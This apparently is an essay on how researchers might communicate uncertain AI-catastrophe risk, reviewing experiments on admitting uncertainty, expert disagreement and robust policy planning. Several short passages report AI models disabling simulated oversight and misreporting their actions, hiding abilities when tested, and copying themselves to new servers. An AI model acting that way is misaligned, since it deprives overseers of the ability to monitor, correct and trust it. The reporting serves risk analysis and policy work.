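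The corrected figure of 40% fell outside the cautious representative's range of 50% to 70%, so she had been wrong too. People seem to have forgiven her error because she had warned them that her knowledge was incomplete. But the two announcements also differed in other ways. The confident one promised an end to restrictions, and some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to that promise. The participants were mostly young women who already had little trust in the government.

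Stedtnitz and colleagues tested versions that differed less from one another. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 British adults figures for either the effectiveness or the serious side effects of a hypothetical vaccine. People saw a single estimate, that estimate with a range, or the estimate with a range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. A few minutes later they read an update from the manufacturer, with a figure that was worse than the estimate but just inside the range. In the safety version, the rate of serious side effects rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

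At the first stage, neither the range nor the explanation lowered people's willingness to be vaccinated. The only drawback was that people who read the explained range for side effects rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. They had some reason to, because the explanation mentioned that side effects might emerge later.

At the second stage, people who had seen a range for effectiveness were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the single estimate. The result for side effects was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance. The range did little to stop people's opinion of the vaccine itself from falling, and the update had given them good reason to lower it. People who had seen a range were more likely to say that the vaccine was as effective or safe "as expected", which fits the idea that the range had prepared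 them.

The benefits were modest because the bad news had done little damage. Across the sample, willingness to be vaccinated fell by only 0.14 points out of six. Stedtnitz and colleagues call the benefits "long-term", but only some questions about people's backgrounds separated the two stages. Their experiment shows that a range reduces the effect of bad news within a single survey, much as McMahon and colleagues' fan charts reduced the effect of a missed inflation forecast. It can't show whether anyone would remember the range a year later.

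Batteux and colleagues describe similar research on other subjects, with less consistent results. After a terrorist attack, people blamed forecasters less if they had admitted uncertainty beforehand. Investors trusted a financial forecaster less if he had been confident and wrong, but they didn't withdraw their money. In research on geological hazards, when an unlikely event occurred, cautious forecasters lost as much credibility as confident ones.

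### Telling people that ignorance is normal

Han and colleagues told people that uncertainty about COVID-19 was to be expected, which seemed to keep the uncertainty from worrying them. They took the idea from research on ambiguity aversion. In experiments they cite, people minded betting on unknown odds less when they learned that nobody else knew the odds either. This suggests that part of the discomfort comes from feeling less informed than other people. Learning that experts don't know either may remove that feeling.

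The evidence that the reassuring message reduced worry is weak. Uncertainty raised worry slightly, and the message brought it down to 0.10 standard deviations above the control group, a difference too small to detect with about 300 people in each group. But people who read the reassurance didn't worry significantly less than people who read about the uncertainty alone, so the message may have helped or its apparent success may have been chance. In 2018, Han and several of the same colleagues had tried a similar message with an invented pandemic, and it made no difference.

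Messages about hope for future discoveries or duties to other people were no better. Worry stayed 0.27 standard deviations above the control group after the hopeful message and 0.20 after the message about duty. The reassurance may also have worked better for Republicans, who worried less than the control group after reading it, than for Democrats and independents, who worried more. Han and colleagues tested several such differences, so this one could easily be a coincidence.

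People's ideas about science probably affect whether they accept messages that admit uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice describe a 2012 experiment in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than people who saw it as a way of finding absolute truths. They also mention focus groups whose members thought one of the most acceptable ways to express uncertainty was to call the information "the best available at present, but things may change".

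Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but the staff of AI companies know things about unreleased models that other people don't. If people dislike uncertainty most when they think someone else has the answer, "nobody knows" may not comfort them much. Reducing worry would not always be an improvement. A message that makes uncertainty seem normal could help readers who are too anxious to act, but it could also give readers already inclined to dismiss the risk another reason to do so.

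### Why the same admission wins one reader and loses another

Several of these experiments found no effect on average. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people welcome an admission of uncertainty when it weakens evidence they dislike and resent it when it weakens evidence they agree with. In an experiment that includes both kinds of people, these reactions would cancel out.

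Their first experiment, in 2023, asked 601 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Some then read that vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, and others read that there was no link. Half the people in each group also read that the evidence was uncertain and why. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, used the same design to study extreme weather. People read either that hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900 or that they had not.

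Without an admission of uncertainty, people trusted evidence much more when it agreed with them. In the hurricane experiment, trust rose by 0.50 standard deviations for each standard deviation of better fit between the evidence and a person's beliefs. With the admission, it rose by only 0.10. The admission raised trust by about 0.4 standard deviations among people whose beliefs fitted the evidence unusually badly, and lowered it by about as much among people whose beliefs fitted it unusually well. Its average effect was 0.02, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that admitting uncertainty made no difference.

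The pattern held for both messages about hurricanes, so it doesn't depend on one political side disliking uncertainty. The evidence from the vaccine experiment is weaker, because the pattern appeared there only when people read that there was no link. Van der Bles and colleagues did not find the pattern with migration figures, and Dries and colleagues suspect that those figures were not controversial enough to produce it.

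Suppose an AI researcher says catastrophe is a serious risk but nobody can say how large. If the pattern carries over, a reader who thinks AI is overhyped will trust her more for admitting the uncertainty, and a reader who is already alarmed will trust her less. If she had said the risk was small but nobody could be sure, the reactions would be reversed.

Trust and belief did not move together. People who thought vaccines were safe trusted the hedged "no link" message less than the confident one, and were more inclined to believe in a link after reading the hedged one. When people read that hurricanes had become more frequent, an admission of uncertainty made them less likely to believe it, whatever they had thought before. A communicator who admits uncertainty may therefore gain a sceptic's trust but weaken belief in the claim.

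Dries and colleagues found no sign that admitting uncertainty drove people further apart, but reports of disagreement among experts can do so. In an experiment with 338 people that both Dries and colleagues and Gustafson and Rice describe, scientists' disagreement about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more favourable towards them and opponents less so. When experts conflict, readers can side with the one they agree with, which they can't do when they learn only that the evidence has gaps.

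### Does candour help people who want delay?

People who want to postpone a policy can quote experts who honestly admit uncertainty. Howe's account of her research, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, recalls the historians' argument that a handful of scientists, the "merchants of doubt", held back public concern about global warming by calling the science too uncertain to justify action. If an AI safety researcher says "we may be wrong, and many of our colleagues think we are", a lobbyist could quote that to argue for delay.

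The experiments give this objection some support. In Gustafson and Rice's review, admitting disagreement does the most damage. Dries and colleagues' results suggest that an admission can weaken belief in a warning even among people who already accept it. The assessors in Wiedemann and colleagues' experiment lost credibility when they called a hazard only likely, which is relevant to AI because much of the argument there is about whether a danger exists at all.

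A safety researcher can't keep the disagreement about AI secret. Critics answered Hubinger within days, and anyone who searches for p(doom) will find estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. She can only decide whether people hear about it from her first. If they hear about it first from a lobbyist, they may conclude that she hid it, which is roughly what happened to the confident government representative in Batteux and colleagues' experiment.

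*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information had been missing, including about harms and uncertainties. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who had decided against the vaccine might well blame the government afterwards. But the respondents' complaint gives no reason to think that more confidence would have persuaded them.

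Overstating agreement can also backfire. Gustafson and Rice describe a 2014 study in which people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists and lowered it among people who didn't, possibly because the second group took near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. Claims of near-unanimity may therefore work least well on the people an advocate most needs to persuade.

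Confidence in an alarming result can also hurt the cause of people who want action. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2024) discuss an influential study that projected rapid sea-level rise from the Antarctic ice sheet. They warn that planners who accept such findings too early may build the wrong defences and then suffer "whiplash" when the science changes. They recommend that planners act on a claim only after a diverse group of experts has judged the evidence strong enough. That rule would suit long-lived sea walls better than AI, where some forecasters expect the crucial events to happen before experts could agree.

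The objection is strongest when one decision matters much more than the rest, because the benefits of candour in the vaccine experiments came after a correction. If a legislature votes once on AI safety and nobody discovers an exaggeration until later, the person who exaggerated might win the vote and lose her reputation afterwards. A safety researcher considering this strategy would have to be confident that nobody would notice the exaggeration before the vote, that she would never need the public's trust again, and that she was right about the risk. Since experts disagree about the risk, she has less reason than most people to be confident that she is right about it.

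Communicators may be able to prepare readers for the lobbyist's argument. Gustafson and Rice list two experiments on climate change, with 714 and 2,167 people, in which messages about disagreement made people think scientists were less certain. Warning people beforehand about such misleading messages could eliminate the effect. That warning was honest because climate scientists do agree that people are warming the planet. AI experts have no such agreement, so communicators could not honestly tell readers to distrust reports of disagreement. They could only warn that some people will use the disagreement as a reason to do nothing, and explain why that doesn't follow. Neither experiment tested that kind of warning.

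## What this implies for how safety researchers present risk

A safety researcher who admits what she doesn't know may gain a sceptic's trust but weaken his belief in her warning. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what she wants to achieve.

### Informing or persuading

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) advises scientists to inform people without trying to persuade them. The other four rules are to cover benefits and harms without treating weak evidence as strong, to disclose uncertainty, to say how good the evidence is, and to warn people about likely misinformation. Most messages fall somewhere between informing and persuading. The Communication Initiative's summary of the group's advice, also titled *Five Rules for Evidence Communication*, recommends working out where a message falls before writing it.

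Someone who sets out to inform has succeeded if readers understand the evidence, even if they don't change what they do. Britain's Food Standards Agency accepts in a toolkit that the right response to a risk may be to "do nothing at all".

A message designed only to avoid dismissal can mislead. Suppose a researcher drafts several warnings and keeps the one that the fewest readers dismiss. "AI could kill a tenth of humanity by 2030" would probably beat "the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2100". But the experts on the LEAP panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.3% chance, so readers who believed the first warning would be far more alarmed than the experts. The researcher would count those readers as successes, and a reader who had studied the evidence and found it weak as a failure. She would learn more by asking readers how likely they now think such a catastrophe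 is and comparing their answers with the panel's.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the five rules together. Three of them had helped write the rules. In April 2021 they gave unvaccinated British adults either a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from the National Health Service's website, or a balanced one with trial results, side-effect rates and gaps in knowledge. People trusted the two texts about equally (5.28 and 5.39 out of 7) and were equally willing to be vaccinated.

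In a second experiment, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power station. They trusted the balanced text slightly more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more in favour of building the station. In both experiments, people who started with neutral or negative views trusted the balanced text more. The 14% who were keenest on vaccines trusted the persuasive text slightly more.

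Kerr and colleagues can't say whether the persuasive text raised support for the power station or the balanced one lowered it, because they didn't ask about support beforehand. Both persuasive texts also argued that something was safe, whereas an AI warning argues that something is dangerous. Still, the second experiment suggests that a researcher may have to choose between trust and support. A risk assessment for a government should be balanced. A campaigner can argue for a ban, but she should say she is campaigning and include the evidence that might change a reader's mind.

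### How people present AI risk now

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky put their thesis in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if developers keep making AI smarter with today's methods and the systems end up with strange drives of their own, "we die as a side effect". The thesis is conditional, so readers can't reject it on the grounds that nobody knows when, or whether, such a system will be built. But the title presents it as certain that building one would kill everyone, which is the claim sceptics dispute.

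On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the argument at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 61% of people chose the same band both times. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

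Newcomers to the subject changed their views most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Newcomers can reasonably change their minds more, since they have more to learn, but it is less obvious that an hour on a disputed question should make them so much surer of the answer. The event had no control group, and about half the audience of 180 didn't complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares calculate that the answers were 3,734 times as likely if the event tended to move people upwards as they would be if moves up and down were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The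 survey covered only opinions, so we don't know whether the evening led anyone to act or to despair.

Geoffrey Irving gives a probability and admits ignorance in the same passage of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die because of smarter-than-human AI, but he isn't claiming precision. He means that the most basic debates about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

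Irving makes clear that the figure is his own, and he treats ignorance as a reason to act. But 50% is an awkward way to express ignorance. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported that some people say "50%" when they mean that they don't know. Irving's readers may take his figure as either an estimate of even odds or an admission that he doesn't know.

Ignorance alone doesn't imply a 50% chance of extinction, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing might divide the future into "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" and give each half. If she divided it into extinction, survival without control over AI, and survival with control, she would give extinction a third. Irving instead bases his estimate on what AI could do, what goals it might have and how people will respond, but a reader who sees only the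 number can't know that.

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) focuses more on the argument than on reaching a verdict. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He admits that he had avoided the subject because he feared the responsibilities it might bring. He wondered how he could face his baby grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did not make a big effort to reduce it.

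In Witte's model of fear, people avoid a threat because they feel helpless, but Gowers was avoiding a duty. A more frightening message would have given him more reason to avoid the subject. A modest first step might have helped more. In his case, that step was an invitation to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for mathematicians.

Gowers also describes arguments about extinction as layered, with the objections that occur to people immediately at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those replies. His own early objection was that an AI would need to have desires before it could want to kill us. He asks people who dismiss the risk for such reasons to learn the replies. A reader who follows the layers can see where she stops agreeing, though she needs time and some taste for argument.

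The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, is the longest and most cautious of these texts. It makes no policy recommendations and gives no probability for a loss of control. It reports that some experts find it implausible that AI could escape human control, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the result could be so severe. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations of what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

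Bengio and colleagues describe that risk with ordinary words such as "uncertain" and "implausible". The IPCC uses a scale with five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence supports a statement and how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to test language models, explains the scale. "AI models sometimes recognise that someone is testing them" would rate high on it, and "AI will escape human control" would rate low. A scale like this would help officials see which statements they can rely on. But the IPCC mostly leaves out statements that rate "very low", and a panel on AI that did the same might drop the dangers that governments most need to consider.

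Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, slow down, continue or accelerate. Each scenario has a historical parallel, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off in the 1960s, or DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster. They call all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability.

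Presenting scenarios without probabilities avoids false precision, but it also makes them hard to revise. The report estimated that AI could complete software tasks of about 20–30 minutes with 80% success. By May, METR's figure was 3.1 hours. That increase should probably have made a reader think a stall was less likely, but without starting probabilities she couldn't say how much less.

### Plans that work in several futures

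Bengio and colleagues say that uncertainty about future progress makes it essential to plan for several scenarios, with rules that can adapt or still work if progress speeds up or slows down. One method for such planning comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes, who published a definition of deep uncertainty in 2003. They recommend looking for a robust policy, meaning one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of plausible futures.

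Suppose a government compares three policies on AI. The invented numbers below add the cost of each policy to the harm that still happens.

| Policy | AI proves fairly harmless | AI does moderate harm | AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Incident reports, outside testing and a pause prepared in case it is needed | 2 | 12 | 50 |
| A long pause now | 40 | 40 | 40 |

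The government can compare policies by how far each might fall short of the best one, without assigning a probability to each future. Having no new rules could leave it 60 worse off than necessary if AI is very dangerous, and a long pause could leave it 40 worse off if AI proves fairly harmless. The prepared pause is the robust choice because it is never more than 10 worse than the best one.

That result depends on the government noticing the danger in time. If warnings came so late that the prepared pause scored worse than 80 in the dangerous future, a long pause now would be the more robust policy. Irving expects the warnings to come too late. Bengio and colleagues offer some support for this view, since models that can tell when they are being tested may hide dangerous abilities. A government that can't settle whether the risk is 5% or 50% could still find out how often testers have missed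 abilities that later came to light.

Robust planning gives far-fetched futures as much weight as likely ones, so someone who includes enough disasters can make almost any precaution look necessary. Planners still need a rough idea of which futures are plausible enough to include.

A signpost is an observation that planners agree in advance would make them change the plan. Britain's Environment Agency uses signposts to protect London from flooding. Its plan for the Thames estuary keeps several options open, and officials monitor sea level and other indicators to decide when to switch between them.

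For AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring how well systems do on real tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear. These indicators are incomplete as signposts because they don't specify what level would trigger action or who would be responsible for taking it. A complete signpost might be a rule that if outside testers find that a model can copy itself to new servers without help, its developer must withhold it until the testers are satisfied with the safeguards. Ordinary readers who don't know whom to believe about extinction can also use signposts, by asking their government what signs it is watching for and what it would do if it saw them.

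### Rewriting a warning

The zoologist John Krebs drew up a checklist for communicating in a crisis, which The Communication Initiative reproduces. It has communicators tell people what they know, what they don't know, what they are doing to find out, what people can do meanwhile, and that the advice will change. The sentence "Experts warn that AI could wipe out humanity" leaves out most of this. The six steps below cover similar ground for AI, and each ends by grading its evidence as tested on AI, tested on other subjects, or inferred.

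"Before 2100, AI might cause a catastrophe that kills more than one in ten people" specifies both an event and a period. The event is broader than extinction because the LEAP panel's most useful estimates are for the broader event. A writer who wants to keep "extinction" needs different numbers. The wording of a question clearly affects the estimates that AI researchers give, but it is an inference that defining the event also helps people who read those estimates.

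**Central estimate and range.** A researcher could write, "The median expert on one large panel put the chance at 5%, or 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid." Giving a range around a central figure reduced trust in official statistics very little, so this step is *tested on other subjects*. But 2% and 10% are medians for two different futures, so calling them "the range of expert opinion" would make the experts sound far more united than they are.

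Some readers may find a comparison to coin tosses easier to understand than a percentage. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains a range of 25% to 50% this way. The low end is the chance of two heads in a row, and the high end is the chance of heads on one toss. Similarly, a 10% chance is a little lower than the chance of three heads in a row, and a 2% chance is a little higher than the chance of six.

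Safety researchers can explain who disagrees and why, for example: "A former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, while other researchers think a catastrophe like this is implausible. Part of the disagreement is about what future AI systems will be able to do and whether they will act against people's wishes." Tests on other subjects have mostly found that admitting disagreement hurts credibility, but readers will find out about it anyway. Explaining the disagreement might stop them from attributing it to incompetence or bias, though this is an inference.

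Safety researchers can say plainly what nobody knows, for example, "Nobody has a tested way to calculate the risk." *Five rules for evidence communication* calls for "unapologetic uncertainty" and adds that experts who don't know should say what they will do to find out, and by when. Researchers have tested such admissions on other subjects, where they helped about as often as they hurt.

Researchers can tell people what would change the estimate, for example, "The estimates will change, and they should rise if AI progress is rapid or if AI systems start to evade human checks outside the laboratory." Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) recommends planning in advance how to tell people that guidance has changed. This step is *tested on other subjects*, because in vaccine experiments a warning of uncertainty softened the effect of later bad news. The choice of these two developments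 as signs to watch for is *inferred*.

Safety researchers could tell readers what can be done and by whom, for example: "Governments can make companies report serious incidents and let outsiders test their systems, which could also show whether the danger is growing. You can ask your representatives whether they support this." Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but mostly for things that one person could do alone, so the effect for a political step is *inferred*. The second sentence of the example leaves the reader free to oppose the measures. Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could give balanced evidence and also make an open recommendation, but they didn't test such a text.

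The full statement reads:

> Before 2100, AI might cause a catastrophe that kills more than one in ten people. The median expert on one large panel put the chance at 5%, or 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, while other researchers think a catastrophe like this is implausible. Researchers disagree partly about what future AI systems will be able to do and whether they will act against people's wishes. Nobody has a tested way to calculate the risk. The estimates will change, and they should rise if AI progress is rapid or if AI systems start to evade human checks outside the laboratory. Governments can require companies to report serious incidents and to let outsiders test their systems, which could show whether the danger is growing. You can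 ask your representatives whether they support this.

The original had eight words and this has about 160. For a headline or a short interview, the first two sentences and the one about governments would be enough.

### Readers who hate not knowing

A writer could publish a risk statement in layers, starting with a short version, followed by the full one, and then the forecasts, methods and critics' replies. Readers should decide how much of it to read, because the writer can't tell which of them are intolerant of uncertainty, and those who later discovered that she had withheld a range of estimates might well feel deceived.

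People who score high on different halves of the uncertainty scale may need different help. Someone with a high prospective score wants to know what is coming and may keep checking for news, so a date for the next update would give her a reason to stop until then. Someone with a high inhibitory score may find a list of ten possible actions harder to face than one action with a clear end, such as writing to a named official.

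It might also help to tell readers that they can take that step without deciding who is right about p(doom). But Appel and Gerlach's exercise in tolerating uncertainty did little for people's decisions in their own lives, so one sentence may not help much either. All of this advice is inferred, and a web page is no substitute for treatment if a reader's anxiety is severe.

### What officials need

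An official has to choose a policy, a budget and a date, and a median estimate of 5% isn't enough to decide any of them. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and the answers would help the official more than the median alone. The paper on fairness evaluation likewise recommends describing the knowledge behind an estimate and how strong that knowledge is.

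A briefing based on Bengio and colleagues might report that, in laboratory tests, AI models have switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. It might also note that, as of December 2025, models rarely behaved this way in ordinary use and failed at long tasks. The date matters because METR's results have already weakened the point about long tasks.

Researchers should also state in the briefing how much each policy would change the risk, what it would cost and when it would be too late to adopt it. If any of these is unknown, they should say so next to the decision it affects. Planners for sea-level rise have often read that the future is deeply uncertain and then relied on a single projection. A signpost with a threshold and a responsible official is harder to ignore than a paragraph on uncertainty, because the official has to report on it.

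### Does hedging cost urgency?

Campaigners for a pause could complain that the rewritten statement is too calm. In the experiments on nuclear power and hurricanes, the more candid texts persuaded people less, which gives this complaint some support.

Researchers can convey urgency about a small probability without exaggerating. They can point out that a 5% chance that at least 800 million people die means at least 40 million expected deaths. They can also say how long people have left to act. Irving's essay admits ignorance but is still urgent, because he argues that decisions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

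An overconfident researcher can also lose trust that she will need later. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that if they are right, nobody will be left to remember what they said, but that answer works only for someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe.

### Does anybody read the caveats?

Some readers notice when a text discloses uncertainty. In Kerr and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the balanced text as more open about uncertainty than the persuasive one. But the survey checked whether they were paying attention, and people scrolling through the news may read less carefully.

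Clear language matters as well as completeness. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, nearly all the people who said official messages had made them more sceptical of vaccines blamed communication they couldn't understand. A caveat in technical language could add to that problem.

Editors are a bigger obstacle to communicating uncertainty than readers. After Hubinger's post in September, a headline dropped his "more than" and presented his opinion as fact. TIME's summary of Irving's essay for search engines and social media quotes the 50% but omits his statement that he isn't claiming precision. A caveat should be in the same sentence as the number, because one in the next paragraph is easy to lose. If Irving had written "nobody knows, but my own guess is about 50%", an editor would have had to cut part of the sentence to remove the doubt.
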